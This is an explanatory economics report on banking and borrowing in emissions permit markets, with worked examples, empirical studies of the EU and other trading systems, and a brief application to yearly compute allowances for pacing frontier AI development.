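# Banking and Borrowing Permits over Time: Harm from Stocks, Harm from Flows, and the Case of AI Capability Growth

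## Permits, banking and borrowing, and the two kinds of harm

Cap-and-trade is a method of limiting pollution. A government caps the total amount of a pollutant that a group of firms may release, issues permits for that amount, and requires each firm to hand one back for every unit it emits. A permit, called an "allowance" in many programmes, lets its holder emit one unit, usually one tonne, and firms may buy and sell permits among themselves. Permits have a price because the government issues fewer than firms would use if permits were free.

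For half a century the standard economic remedy for pollution was a tax, which Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, traces the alternative to John Dales, who in 1968 suggested creating tradable property rights in pollution. The International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP), a forum of governments, reports in *Emissions Trading Worldwide* (2026) that 41 emissions trading systems are now in force and cover 26% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

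A cap normally tightens over the years on a set schedule. The European Union's cap for power stations and factories was 1,386 million tonnes in 2024, according to ICAP's *Compare ETS*, a database of the rules of emissions trading systems. Each year until 2027, the EU lowers the cap by 4.3% of those installations' average annual emissions in 2008–2012, and from 2028 it lowers it by 4.4%. About half of the world's systems instead tie the number of permits to firms' output, so the total rises and falls with production. China's system, the largest, does this, though its government plans to move to an absolute cap. The theory of banking and borrowing mostly assumes a fixed number of permits, so applying its results to output-based systems requires care.

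A firm's marginal abatement cost is the cost of cutting one more unit of emissions. W. David Montgomery showed in 1972 that trade in permits brings every firm's marginal abatement cost to the permit price, and so reaches the cap at the lowest total cost. A firm that can cut another unit for less than the price gains by cutting it and selling the permit, while a firm whose next cut would cost more gains by buying one. Trading continues until no firm can gain from it.

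In an invented example, two firms would each emit 50 units without limits, and the government gives each 25 permits. At the first firm, each further unit costs 1.25 more to cut than the one before. At the second, which has older equipment, each costs 5 more. If they cannot trade, each cuts 25 units. The last unit costs the first firm about 31 and the second 125, and together they spend 1,953. If they can trade, the permit price settles at 50. The first firm cuts 40 units and sells 15 permits to the second, which cuts 10. Their total cost falls to 1,250, both firms are better off, and total emissions are still 50.

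The government did not need to know either firm's costs to get this result. Hasegawa and Salant (2015) point out in their survey of the field, *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits*, that this is a large part of why permits appeal to economists. Because a single price leads all firms to cut until their next unit costs the same, one can also add their cuts together and treat them as one big firm with one cost curve, as Weitzman does. For the two firms above, the joint marginal cost equals the number of units they have cut between them.

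### Banking and borrowing in existing programmes

Banking and borrowing move permits between dates, as trade moves them between firms. A firm banks when it saves an unused permit for a later period, and borrows when it uses a later period's permit now. Most of the theory assumes that permits move between periods one for one, but a government can require a firm to give up more than one later permit for each permit it borrows.

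Australia does that. Its Safeguard Mechanism gives each large industrial facility a baseline, the amount it may emit before it has to surrender credits. The Clean Energy Regulator's *Borrowing adjustment application guideline* (2026) includes an example in which a facility called Metalcraft has a baseline of 200,000 tonnes and emits 220,000. Metalcraft may borrow up to 10% of its baseline from the following year, which is just enough to cover the excess of 20,000. The following year's baseline then falls from 195,000 tonnes to 173,000, a reduction equal to the 20,000 borrowed plus a surcharge of 10% of that amount. The surcharge was 2% for borrowing in 2024–25 and earlier. The regulator must also be satisfied that the facility is likely to emit more than 100,000 tonnes in the year of repayment, the threshold above which the scheme applies.

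Borrowing of this open kind is rare. The World Bank's *Carbon Pricing Dashboard*, which lists about forty trading systems in force in 2026, records banking for nearly all of them but borrowing for only two, Australia's and Viet Nam's, plus a "limited overdraw" in the United Kingdom. It also lists South Korea as a system without borrowing, but this looks like an error, because the far more detailed Korean entry in ICAP's *Compare ETS* sets out borrowing limits for each phase. In 2026 a Korean firm may borrow up to 30% of what it owes. In each of the next three years its limit drops by half of the share it borrowed the year before, so a firm that borrows the full 30% in 2026 may borrow only 15% in 2027. Korea also restricts banking. A firm with a surplus must sell some permits before it can bank any, and in 2026 it may carry over up to six times its net sales, a multiple that rises to ten by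 2030.

| Programme | Banking | Borrowing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Acid Rain Program (sulphur dioxide) | Unlimited | None | Hasegawa and Salant |
| US NOx Budget Program (nitrogen oxides) | Yes, with a levy in permits on use above a threshold | None | Hasegawa and Salant |
| European Union | Yes, since 2008 | None | ICAP |
| Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (power plants in north-eastern US states) | Yes | None | World Bank |
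| China, national system | Capped since 2024 | Only in 2021 and 2022 | ICAP |
| South Korea | Tied to net sales | Up to 30% of the firm's obligation in 2026, within a phase | ICAP |
| Viet Nam | Yes | Up to 15% of the next phase's allocation | World Bank |
| Australia | Yes | Up to 10% of the baseline, with a 10% surcharge | Clean Energy Regulator |
| Japan | None | None | World Bank |

An official ban on borrowing can mislead, because firms hand in permits some time after they emit, and the delay amounts to a loan. Hasegawa and Salant reproduce a comparison by Stephen Holland and Michael Moore of the rules as they stood around 2013. The EU had no provision for borrowing, but its firms could cover one year's emissions with the next year's permits, without limit. Firms in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative settled every three years and could borrow freely within that period. California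 had the same three-year cycle but required firms to hand in 30% of the permits they owed each year. Firms therefore do a good deal of short-term borrowing in programmes that officially forbid it, and the important distinction is between borrowing over a year or two and borrowing over a decade.

### Flow harm and stock harm

Pollution does damage in two ways, and the difference matters a great deal once permits can move through time.

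Flow harm depends on the current rate of emission. Nitrogen oxides from traffic and power stations react in sunlight to form ozone, the main irritant in summer smog. Wind and chemical reactions clear the ozone within days or weeks, so what asthma sufferers breathe in July depends on July's emissions and not on what the same power stations released three years earlier.

Stock harm depends on the amount that has accumulated so far. Carbon dioxide is the usual case. A tonne released in 1990 and a tonne released last year sit in the same atmosphere and trap heat side by side, and the warming depends on how much is up there in total. Economists describe the accumulation with one equation:

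dS/dt = E − γS

Here S is the stock, E is the yearly rate of emission, γ (gamma) is the decay rate, the share of the stock that disappears each year, and dS/dt is the rate at which the stock changes. If firms emit 10 units a year and 5% of the stock disappears each year, the stock grows while it is below 200 units, because fewer than 10 units disappear each year. At 200 units, decay equals emissions and the stock stops growing. In general, steady emissions move the stock towards E/γ.

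The equation also shows that flow harm is the limiting case of stock harm, where the stock hardly lasts. When γ is very large, as for smog, the stock adjusts almost at once to E/γ and rises and falls with emissions, so harm from the stock is equivalent to harm from the flow. At the other extreme, where γ is zero, nothing disappears and the stock is the sum of all past emissions. Real pollutants lie along this range. Methane stays in the air for about twelve years on average, so its γ is roughly 8%. Carbon dioxide has no single decay rate, because oceans and plants take up part of each year's emissions fairly soon while a sizeable part remains for many centuries. For simplicity, economic models often give it one small γ anyway.

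Several pollutants do both kinds of harm. Sulphur dioxide from coal plants irritates the lungs of people downwind on the day it is emitted. It also falls as acid rain, and the acid builds up in soils and lakes over decades. The gas itself leaves the air within days, so Hasegawa and Salant are imprecise when, following a 1985 book by Tom Tietenberg, they class it with carbon dioxide as a gas that accumulates in the atmosphere. Nitrogen oxides form ozone in the short run and load rivers and soils with nitrogen in the long run. Methane accumulates in the atmosphere and warms the planet, and it also helps form ozone. A banking rule that suits one kind of damage from these pollutants may suit the other badly.

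### Does the date matter?

Economists compare costs and harms that fall at different dates by discounting, which means marking down future amounts by a yearly rate called the discount rate. At 4% a year, a cost of 100 that falls ten years from now counts as 100/1.04¹⁰, or about 68, today. Firms discount at the return their capital could earn elsewhere, which is the private rate. A government that weighs harm to the public may prefer a lower, social rate, and the gap between the two matters later in this report.

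A cap fixes total emissions, and one-for-one banking and borrowing change only when firms emit. The central question is whether that timing affects the harm.

According to Hasegawa and Salant, the earliest work on trading permits over time left out damage and asked only how firms could meet a cumulative target at the least discounted cost. Tietenberg compared permits to an exhaustible resource, such as ore in a mine, where the stock is fixed and the only problem is when to use it. This approach works if a tonne does the same damage whenever a firm emits it. If the damage depends on timing, the cheapest path for firms may be a poor one for everybody else, and it has to be compared with the first-best, the path that minimises abatement cost plus harm under full information. Uncertainty about future costs and changes in government caps complicate the problem further.

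Proposals to pace frontier AI development, meaning to slow or schedule the growth of the most capable AI systems, became prominent in 2026. Any such proposal that sets a yearly allowance, for instance a ceiling on the computing power a developer may use for training, needs a rule for unused and overdrawn amounts. A developer that leaves a third of its allowance unused may want to train something larger the next year, and one that exceeds its allowance may offer to use less the next year. A regulator could accept both requests, refuse both, or charge for them. The sensible choice depends on whether the danger lies in how fast capability grows or in how far it has already grown, and people who favour pacing do not all have the same danger in mind.

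A small invented economy illustrates the question. It lasts for two periods of ten years, and without regulation its firms would emit 100 units in each. Their marginal abatement cost equals the number of units they have cut in that period, as it does for the two firms above taken together. The first unit costs 1, the fiftieth costs 50, and cutting *a* units costs *a*²/2 in total. The government issues 50 permits in each period, so firms have to cut 100 units across the two periods. The discount rate is 50% per period, or about 4% a year compounded, so a cost in the second period counts for two thirds as much as the same cost in the first.

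Suppose first that the government forbids banking and borrowing. Firms cut 50 units in each period, and the permit price is 50 both times. Each period's cuts cost 50²/2, or 1,250. Discounted to the first period, the second 1,250 is worth 833, so the total cost is 2,083.

If the government allows both banking and borrowing, the only remaining constraint is that emissions over the two decades add up to 100 units. Firms might borrow 20 permits and emit 70 units, then 30, or bank 20 and emit 30, then 70. If the pollutant never decays, the stock after twenty years is 100 units on either path, the same as if firms had emitted 50 in each decade. After ten years, however, the stock is 70 units on the first path and 30 on the second, and on both paths firms emit 70 units in one decade, 40% more than if they had split emissions evenly.

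## How firms spread permits over time

When the government fixes 50 permits for each decade and does not let firms borrow between decades, the price in the small economy is 50 in both. Every firm would like to borrow. By emitting one more unit in the first decade, a firm would avoid a cut that costs 50. It could invest that 50 at the discount rate of 50% per period and have 75 by the second decade, when the extra cut it owes would cost only 50.

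Suppose the government now allows borrowing. Each permit firms borrow lets them cut one unit less in the first decade but requires them to cut one more in the second, so the price falls by 1 in the first decade and rises by 1 in the second. After five borrowed permits, the prices are 45 and 55. A cost of 55 in the second decade is worth 55/1.5, or about 37, in the first, so a firm still gains about 8 by borrowing another permit. After ten, the prices are 40 and 60, and since 60/1.5 is 40, firms gain nothing by borrowing more. They therefore cut 40 units in the first decade and 60 in the second, and emit 60 and then 40. Their cuts cost 800 in the first decade and 1,800 in the second, or 1,200 after discounting. The total is 2,000, compared with 2,083 when the dates are fixed.

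### The price rises at the discount rate

Traders would also act if the price rose too steeply. With prices of 30 and then 70, anyone could buy a permit, bank it and more than double their money, and the rush to buy would push the early price up and the later one down. Moving a permit between dates stops being profitable only when the price rises at exactly the discount rate *r*:

p_t = p_0 × (1 + r)^t

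Economists call this Hotelling's rule, after Harold Hotelling, who derived it for mines in 1931. A mine owner can sell a tonne of ore today and invest the proceeds, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. Owners are willing to do some of both only if the price, minus the cost of digging, rises at the rate of interest. The analogy with permits is close but imperfect. In *A Note on Market Power in an Emission Permits Market with Banking*, Liski and Montero (2003) point out that permits cost nothing to extract, that the firms holding them also use them, and that the market continues after the stock runs out because the government keeps issuing more.

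A firm minimises the discounted cost of cutting its emissions. When it may bank and borrow freely, its only constraint is that its permits cover its emissions over the whole programme. An extra permit of any date relaxes that constraint equally, so permits of all dates have the same present value, usually written λ (lambda). At each date the firm cuts emissions until the discounted cost of cutting one more unit equals λ, so its marginal abatement cost grows at the discount rate. Rubin (1996), in *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing*, proved this for a programme of fixed length in continuous time, and showed that firms acting separately meet the total emissions limit at the lowest joint cost.

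In the small economy, if firms cut 40 + *x* units in the first decade and 60 − *x* in the second, the discounted cost is 2,000 + (5/6)*x*². The cost is therefore lowest when they cut 40 and then 60. Small shifts add little. Moving one unit between decades adds less than 1 to the cost, moving ten adds 83 and moving thirty adds 750. These figures leave out the harm that the emissions do.

Under Hotelling's rule the price rises by half from the first decade to the second in every case, but the change in emissions also depends on how much firms would emit without regulation and on the cost of cuts. Suppose that without regulation firms would emit 130 units in the second decade instead of 100. They then have to cut 130 units in all. They cut 52 in the first decade and 78 in the second, so emissions rise slightly, from 48 to 52. Suppose instead that unregulated emissions stay at 100 units in each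 decade, but a new technique halves the cost of cuts in the second. Firms then delay their cuts, making 25 units in the first decade at a price of 25 and 75 in the second at a price of 37.5, so emissions fall from 75 to 25.

Rubin's result depends on a competitive market. Liski and Montero find that a large firm holding the whole stock of banked permits sells them slowly. The price then starts above the competitive path and rises more slowly than the discount rate, and the stock lasts longer.

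The result also depends on firms reporting their emissions honestly, which is harder to ensure as the permit price rises. According to Lappi's *Emissions trading, non-compliance and bankable permits*, a firm reports honestly as long as the penalty it expects for hiding one unit of emissions is at least the permit price. In the small economy, an expected penalty of 50 would keep firms honest while the price is 40 but not once it reaches 60, so a penalty could work for years and then fail without any change in the rules.

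### The dates on the permits

The timing of the government's permit issues doesn't affect when firms emit, because only the total number of permits enters their constraint. With 100 permits in all, firms emit 60 in the first decade and 40 in the second. If the government issues 50 in each decade, they borrow 10. If it issues 70 and then 30, they bank 10. If it issues all 100 in the second decade, they borrow 60.

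The dates on which permits are issued start to matter when the government bars borrowing, as most programmes officially do. The table gives the discounted cost of meeting the same 100-unit total under different rules.

| Permits issued, first and second decade | What firms do if free to choose | Cost with banking and borrowing | Cost with banking only | Cost with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 30 | Bank 10 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,083 |
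| 60, 40 | Use permits as issued | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 50, 50 | Borrow 10 | 2,000 | 2,083 | 2,083 |
| 30, 70 | Borrow 30 | 2,000 | 2,750 | 2,750 |

With banking alone, firms can reach the cheapest path as long as they receive at least 60 permits in the first decade. If they receive fewer, they cannot borrow the shortfall from the second. In the last row, the price is 70 in the first decade and 30 in the second, so firms would save money if they could use some second-decade permits in the first.

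The other founding result comes from a 1996 paper on electricity companies, in which Cronshaw and Kruse proved that a market with banking but no borrowing also meets its target at the least discounted cost. Hasegawa and Salant observe that the proof compares the market with a planner who cannot use a permit before its date either. The government chooses those dates, so there is little reason to bind the planner to them. Firms in the last row spend 750 more than a planner who could choose freely.

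Cronshaw and Kruse also allowed for regulators who limit some companies' profits, as American states did with their power companies. A company that cannot keep the full gain from a rising permit price has less reason to seek that gain, so it may hold permits even when their price rises more slowly than the interest rate. But the price cannot rise faster than the interest rate as long as at least one firm keeps its own gains.

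### Saving without borrowing

When the government bars borrowing, the permit price rises at the discount rate as long as firms have banked permits. When the bank is empty, the price rises more slowly or falls, and firms would like to borrow. The price cannot rise faster than the discount rate, because permits cost nothing to store and someone would buy and hold them if they expected a faster rise.

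Firms therefore bank permits only if the cap tightens so quickly that, without banking, the price would rise faster than the discount rate. In the small economy, a first issue of 50 permits makes the price 50, so firms bank only if they expect a price above 75 in the second decade, which requires an issue of fewer than 25 permits. Cutting the issue to 40 or 30 tightens the cap, but not enough for firms to bank. If the second issue is 10, firms bank 6 permits, and the price is 56 in the first decade and 84 in the second.

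*The Economics of Pollution Permit Banking in the Context of Title IV* (Schennach 1998; journal version 2000) models how firms build up and use a bank of permits under the US Acid Rain Program, which issued more permits per power station in its first phase than in its second, which began in 2000. Without banking, the permit price would have jumped when the second phase began. Anyone who foresaw the jump would have bought permits beforehand, so firms save permits during the first phase and use them during the second.

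Two conditions determine how long the bank lasts. The price has to arrive, without a jump, at the level that the tighter cap will support by itself, and over the life of the bank firms have to use exactly the permits they receive. If unregulated emissions are steady and marginal cost is a straight line through zero, as in the small economy, the two combine into one equation for the date τ (tau) when the bank runs out:

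τ − (1 − e^(−rτ))/r = T(Y_H − Y_L)/(U − Y_L)

*T* is the length of the generous phase, Y_H and Y_L are the numbers of permits issued each year in the generous and tight phases, and *U* is what firms would emit each year without regulation. The right-hand side divides the extra permits from the generous phase by the yearly cut required in the tight phase.

In an invented example, firms would emit 100 units a year without a permit system, marginal cost is the same as in the small economy, and the discount rate is 4%. The government issues 80 permits a year for five years and 50 a year after that. Without banking, the price would be 20 for five years and then jump to 50. With banking, the right-hand side of the equation is 5 × 30/50, or 3, and τ is a little over 13 years. The price starts at about 29 and rises 4% a year until it reaches 50. At first, firms emit about 71 units a year and bank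 9 permits a year. By the end of the fifth year they have banked about 62 permits, which they use up over the next eight years as emissions gradually fall to 50. After that the price stays at 50 unless demand for electricity grows, in which case it keeps rising, but by less than 4% a year.

In the first phase of the real programme, from 1995 to 1999, power companies used 26.4 million of the 38.1 million permits they received and banked the rest, about 30%, according to Liski and Montero.

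In this model, as long as the bank doesn't run out before the generous phase ends, only the total number of extra permits matters, not how they are spread across the years. In Schennach's analysis, when firms learn that cutting emissions will become cheaper some years ahead, the permit price falls immediately and they emit more in the meantime. If the cheaper method is available straight away, as when lower rail rates made low-sulphur coal affordable for more power stations, the price also falls, but emissions drop first and rise later because the total number of permits is the same.

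Hasegawa and Salant object that the price after the bank runs out cannot stay flat within a year, even if it is flat from one year to the next. American power companies settled their accounts once a year, so a firm that saw a flat price would do better to keep its money and buy permits just before the deadline than to buy them month by month as it emitted.

Banning banking can do more damage than banning borrowing. The EU did not let firms carry permits from its pilot phase (2005 to 2007) into the next phase, and the price of pilot-phase permits fell almost to zero once it became clear that there were too many. Had firms been able to keep the surplus, its value in later years would have held the price up. *Banking and Borrowing in the EU ETS*, an econometric study of the pilot phase, tests Hotelling's rule and concludes that the ban weakened the price signal.

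### Saving against bad luck

Because firms do not know future prices, the arbitrage argument applies only to the price they expect. As long as the bank is certain to last, the expected price rises at the discount rate, though the actual price may turn out far from it. In the two-decade economy, firms do not save extra permits because of this uncertainty, although it seems natural that they would.

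Suppose unregulated emissions in the second decade are equally likely to be 58 or 142, instead of certain to be 100. If firms use 60 permits in the first decade, 40 remain, so they will have to cut emissions by either 18 or 102 units in the second. The price will then be 18 or 102, which averages 60, as before. Discounted, that average is 40, the same as the first-decade price, so firms have no reason to save more or fewer permits. This result, called certainty equivalence, holds because marginal cost is a straight line, so low emissions reduce the price by as much as high emissions raise it. If marginal cost instead rose at an increasing rate, high emissions would move the price more, the average price would rise, and firms would save more permits.

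Adding a third decade changes the result, even with straight-line costs, if the government bars borrowing. Suppose it issues 60, 40 and 40 permits, and unregulated emissions are 100 in the first and third decades. If they were certain to be 100 in the second as well, the prices would be 40, 60 and 60, and no firm would save permits. Suppose instead that they will be either 58 or 142 in the second decade. If they are 58, firms save permits for the third decade, which keeps the price at about 31 instead of 18. If they are 142, firms cannot borrow permits from the third decade, and the price rises to 102. The average second-decade price is now about 67, which is worth 44 in the first decade, when a permit still costs 40. Firms therefore buy permits in the first decade and hold them.

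Firms stop saving when they have saved 3 permits. The price is then 43 in the first decade and either 30 or 99 in the second, an average of 64.5, which is one and a half times 43. Economists call the 3 permits a precautionary bank. Nobody in the example is averse to risk. Firms save these permits only because the rules let them carry a surplus forward but not borrow to cover a shortage. If the government allowed borrowing, certainty equivalence would return and firms would again plan for the average.

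Schennach was the first to notice that firms banking permits face the same problem as merchants storing grain. A merchant can store part of this year's harvest but cannot use next year's early, so grain prices rise more after a bad harvest than they fall after a good one, and merchants hold stocks even when the expected price does not cover the interest. In the same way, firms keep a bank of permits even when the expected permit price rises more slowly than the discount rate, because the bank might run out when permits are very valuable. In the example, a firm in the unlucky second decade would pay up to 59 for the right to use a third-decade permit early, because a permit is worth 99 to it immediately but only 60/1.5 = 40 if it has to wait.

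### Risk premiums and short horizons

Most firms dislike risk, and permits are risky to own. Their price tends to fall in a recession, when factories need fewer of them and most other investments are also doing badly. Investors who hold permits therefore want a return above the riskless interest rate, and Schennach adds such a premium to the discount rate. The permit price then has to start lower and rise faster. For a company that emits, a permit also insures against a high carbon price, so emitters may accept a smaller premium than outside investors.

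Quemin and Trotignon (2019), in *Emissions trading with rolling horizons*, estimated the discount rate that firms use in the EU market. They began with futures, contracts that fix today the price of a permit to be delivered later. Between 2008 and 2017, the futures price rose by an average of 2.4% to 4.1%, or about 3%, for each additional year until delivery. They then built a model in which firms plan over the whole life of the programme, and found that a discount rate of about 7% would make firms bank as much as they actually did.

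That would mean that firms valued the future far less than the futures market implies. Quemin and Trotignon propose another explanation: firms apply a discount rate near 3% but plan only some years ahead, revising the plan each year. With a 3% rate, a horizon of about a dozen years reproduces the size of the bank as well as the 7% rate does, and it tracks yearly price changes about twice as well. In the later journal version of *Emissions trading with rolling horizons*, which extends the data to 2018, the model also reproduces the price jump that followed the EU's reform that year.

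A variant of the small economy shows why a short horizon resembles a high discount rate. Suppose the government issues 60 permits in the first decade, 40 in the second and none in the third. Firms that look ahead to all three decades start saving permits at once and cut emissions by about 42, 63 and 95 units. Firms that look only one decade ahead save nothing at first, because 60 and 40 is already the cheapest split over two decades. In the second decade they see that no permits will be issued in the third, so they save 4 permits and cut 64 units, then 96. The permit price rises 60% between the first two decades, from 40 to 64. An economist who assumed these firms were far-sighted would conclude that they discounted the future at 60% per decade, when the true rate is 50%.

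The evidence that firms have short planning horizons is mostly circumstantial. Quemin and Trotignon cite a 2009 survey of the power industry in which companies aimed to cover 80% of the emissions they expected in the following year, 40% in the year after and 20% in the third. Futures trading also drops off quickly beyond the nearest delivery dates. Managers told Quemin and Trotignon that a large stock of permits was hard to justify to shareholders because it ties up money outside the firm's main business. Expected changes in the cap give firms another reason not to plan far ahead.

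### Do permit prices follow the rule?

Past prices alone cannot show whether permit prices follow Hotelling's rule, because the rule describes the price path that firms expect at a given moment, and news shifts that path. An EU permit cost €3 in April 2013 and €100 in March 2023, a rise of more than 40% a year. No firm can have expected that, or it would have bought all the permits it could in 2013. Any test of the rule has to separate the price growth that firms expected from the changes caused by news.

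A futures contract for a permit delivered next year should cost today's permit price plus a year's interest, because a trader can buy a permit now, store it and deliver it then. Biais, Hombert and colleagues (2026), in *Cap and Trade with Imperfect Hedging*, find that futures cost more than this, by 0.8% a year on average. Anyone with spare money could have earned that 0.8% on top of interest without price risk. They attribute the gap to a shortage of funds, since a buyer has to pay at once for a stored permit but not for a futures contract. Consistent with this, their data on 966 emitting companies from 2014 to 2020 show that companies with less capital stored fewer permits, bought them later in the year and relied more on futures.

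A gap of 0.8% a year is small compared with the rate itself, and to that extent the rule holds. But the test only checks how steeply futures prices rise with the delivery date. Because permits can be stored, the futures price stays tied to today's price even if the whole market has misjudged how scarce permits will be in twenty years. Futures prices can therefore follow the rule while today's price is much too low. The short horizons in Quemin and Trotignon's model would produce that combination.

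The fit is much worse within a year. *Trading Frictions in Dynamic Cap-and-Trade Markets* (Borri, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 2.8 million entries in the EU's registry from 2005 to 2022. In those years firms had to hand in permits by the end of April, and their net purchases that month were nearly eighteen times those of a typical month. In the data since 2008, the permit price rose by about 9% on average in April. If it had grown at 3% a year, it would have risen by only a quarter of 1% that month. Traders knew the deadline in advance, so in a market without frictions they would have bought permits in the winter and prevented the April price rise.

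Borri and colleagues attribute the April premium to the cost of taking part in the market. Many firms put off buying permits until they have to, and the banks and trading houses that sell to them can hold only a limited stock, so they charge for holding it. In the calibrated model, late buyers pay about €237 million extra in each yearly cycle, and splitting firms into four groups with different deadlines would lower the premium by 58% without changing the cap. Both figures depend on the model, unlike the April returns, which come directly from price data.

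The registry also shows that about 37% of regulated companies do not trade in a given year, though the share fell to about 23% from 2021 on. Two facts weaken this as evidence against a theory in which every firm trades until its marginal cost equals the price. First, Borri and colleagues count each legal entity separately, so a group that trades only through one subsidiary appears as one active company and several idle ones. Second, the idle companies tend to be small. Quemin and Trotignon note that about a third of companies did not trade in the years 2008 to 2012, and that these companies accounted for less than 10% of the cap.

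A short planning horizon affects the spread of emissions over decades more than the rush each April does, because a firm that buys in April instead of January still uses the permit for the same year's emissions. There are signs that horizons have lengthened. In a 2024 study cited by the think tank Bruegel, Sitarz and colleagues found that EU permit prices rose partly because traders began to plan further ahead. If so, some of the increase came from firms taking account of a future scarcity that they had previously ignored.

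## Harm from the current rate

Free borrowing saves the firms in the small economy 83, because they move 10 units of emissions from the second decade to the first, but it can still leave the public worse off. Jonathan Rubin proved in 1996 that free trading over time meets an emissions total at the lowest cost. Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, then compared the emissions firms would choose with the emissions that would be best for society. Lintunen and Kuusela (2015), in *Optimal Management of Markets for Bankable Emission Permits*, credit them as the first to ask whether trading permits over time is good for society.

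Their argument begins with firms that discount future costs and can move permits between dates one for one. If unregulated emissions and the cost of cutting emissions stay the same from year to year, the rising permit price leads these firms to emit less each year, so under a flat cap they borrow permits at the start.

Kling and Rubin also assume that harm depends only on the current rate of emission, that more emissions always do more harm, and that each extra unit does at least as much harm as the one before. Since last year's emissions don't affect this year's harm, the government can work out the best rate for each year separately. At that rate, the next cut would cost as much as the harm it would prevent. If neither the cost of cutting nor the harm from a given rate changes over the years, the best rate stays the same, and firms that borrow emit too much early on and too little later.

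### The small economy with smog

Suppose the pollutant is smog, and *e* units of emissions in a decade do harm worth *e*²/2. The marginal harm, or harm from one more unit, is then *e*. Firms that emit *e* units have cut 100 − *e*, and cutting one more costs 100 − *e*. Marginal harm equals the cost of the next cut at *e* = 50, so the first-best is to emit 50 units in each decade. A cap of 50 permits per decade achieves this if firms cannot bank or borrow permits.

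If the government allows free trading, firms emit 60 units in the first decade and 40 in the second. Harm rises from 1,250 to 1,800 in the first decade and falls from 1,250 to 800 in the second. The increase is 550 and the decrease is worth 300 after discounting, so total harm rises by 250. Firms save 83, so society loses 167.

About two thirds of the extra harm arises because the harm happens earlier. If each unit did harm of 50, ten units would do 500 of harm in the first decade and 333, after discounting, in the second. Moving them to the first decade would therefore add 167, which is still twice what firms save. The other 83 arises because harm rises more than proportionally with the rate, so adding ten units to a smoggy decade does more harm than removing ten from a cleaner one prevents.

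In each decade, cost and harm together come to 2,500 + (*e* − 50)². Emitting 10 units too many or too few therefore costs 100 in the first decade and, after discounting, 67 in the second. Small errors matter little, so if firms borrowed one permit instead of ten, society would lose less than 2.

According to Hasegawa and Salant, Kling and Rubin suggest that a cap with free trading over time could be worse than no regulation, but that doesn't happen here. Without regulation, firms would emit 100 units in each decade and do harm worth 8,333, while cost and harm under the cap with free trading total 4,333. Free trading reduces the cap's benefit by only about 4%.

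### Interest on permits

Kling and Rubin's remedy, called modified banking, still lets firms trade permits over time but changes the repayment ratio. This ratio is the number of later permits a firm must give up for each permit it borrows, or receives for each permit it banks. Under one-for-one trading, the ratio is 1.

A borrowed permit saves a firm the first-decade price, p₁, which grows to 1.5p₁ by the second decade, when the firm has to give up *R* permits worth p₂ each. Firms stop borrowing and banking when the two amounts are equal, so the government should choose the ratio at which they are equal for the efficient prices, meaning the prices that equal marginal harm on the first-best path:

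R = (1 + r) × p₁/p₂

In the small economy, the efficient price is 50 in both decades and the ratio is 1.5. A firm that borrows a permit saves 50, which grows to 75 by the second decade, when the firm owes 1.5 permits worth 75. Firms therefore gain nothing by borrowing or banking, and they use the 50 permits issued in each decade. The ratio is smaller over shorter periods. In Hasegawa and Salant's example, firms discount at 5% a year, and a permit banked or borrowed grows to 1.05 permits after a year.

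A smaller surcharge would reduce borrowing but not end it. If the government required firms to repay 1.1 permits in the second decade for each one borrowed in the first, they would still borrow about 7, compared with 10 under free trading.

A surcharge's effect on borrowing depends on its annual rate. Australia's 10% surcharge applies to a one-year loan. A firm that discounts at 4% and expects a steady price has no reason to pay it merely to postpone a cut, though it might borrow if it were short of permits. At the earlier surcharge of 2%, the same firm would have gained by borrowing. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a country that exceeded its limit in the first period had to make up the excess, plus 30%, in the next period. Over the first period's five years, this comes to about 5.4% a year. The Waxman-Markey bill, which passed the US House of Representatives in 2009 but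 never became law, would have let firms use the next year's permits early and charged interest on permits dated two to five years ahead.

### When harm changes over time

The efficient price is constant in the small economy because costs and harm are the same in both decades. In general, the return on holding a permit has two parts, the interest paid in permits and the rise in the permit's price, and together they have to match what the firm could earn elsewhere. Akao and Managi (2008), in *A Tradable Permit System in an Intertemporal Economy*, write the resulting rule as

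a = r − g

where *a* is the permit interest rate, *r* is the discount rate and *g* is the growth rate of the efficient price, which equals marginal harm. If marginal harm is constant, permits should earn the full discount rate, as Kling and Rubin propose. If it grows at the discount rate, permit interest should be zero, and ordinary one-for-one trading is right. The table applies the rule to variants of the small economy in which something changes in the second decade.

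| Change in the second decade | First-best emissions | Efficient price | Repayment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, then 50 | 50, then 50 | 1.5 |
| Cuts cost half as much | 50, then 33 | 50, then 33 | 2.25 |
| Each unit does 50% more harm, because the city downwind has grown | 50, then 40 | 50, then 60 | 1.25 |
| Unregulated emissions grow from 100 to 150 | 50, then 75 | 50, then 75 | 1 |
| Unregulated emissions grow from 100 to 200 | 50, then 100 | 50, then 100 | 0.75 |

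In the row for the growing city, the efficient price rises 20% over the decade, or about 1.8% a year. Subtracting that from a discount rate of about 4.1% leaves roughly 2.3% a year, which compounds to 25% over ten years.

One-for-one trading is therefore efficient for a flow pollutant if demand for emissions grows at the right rate. In the fourth variant, with 125 permits in total, firms that trade freely emit 50 units and then 75, which is the first-best outcome, however the government dates the permits. If demand grows faster than this, a banked permit should lose value over time, because smog will do more harm later. The US NOx Budget Program lowered the value of banked permits by charging firms a levy when they used many of them.

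Hasegawa and Salant quote Kling and Rubin as limiting their remedy to harm that is "linear and stationary". If harm is proportional to emissions, each additional unit does the same damage however much firms emit, so the efficient price stays constant even when cuts become cheaper. If marginal harm rises with emissions, as it does for smog here, cheaper cuts lower the best rate of emission, and marginal harm falls as a result. Akao and Managi show that the permit interest rate should then exceed the discount rate. In the small economy, a firm should repay 2.25 permits for each one it borrowed before cuts became cheaper.

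The formula uses the firms' own discount rate, even if the government's is lower, because the interest has to cancel the gain that firms see in waiting. The firms' rate is hard to measure. Quemin and Trotignon considered rates of 3% and 7% for EU firms. A firm that borrows one permit for ten years would repay 1.34 permits at 3% and 1.97 at 7%.

### Badly dated caps

Where harm comes from the current rate, a simple ban on banking and borrowing gives the right answer in the small economy only because the government issues 50 permits in each decade, so Kling and Rubin's result is not enough to justify a ban in general. Governments often date permits for other reasons, such as giving an industry time to adjust or putting off an unpopular cut, and a ban then keeps the poor timing in place.

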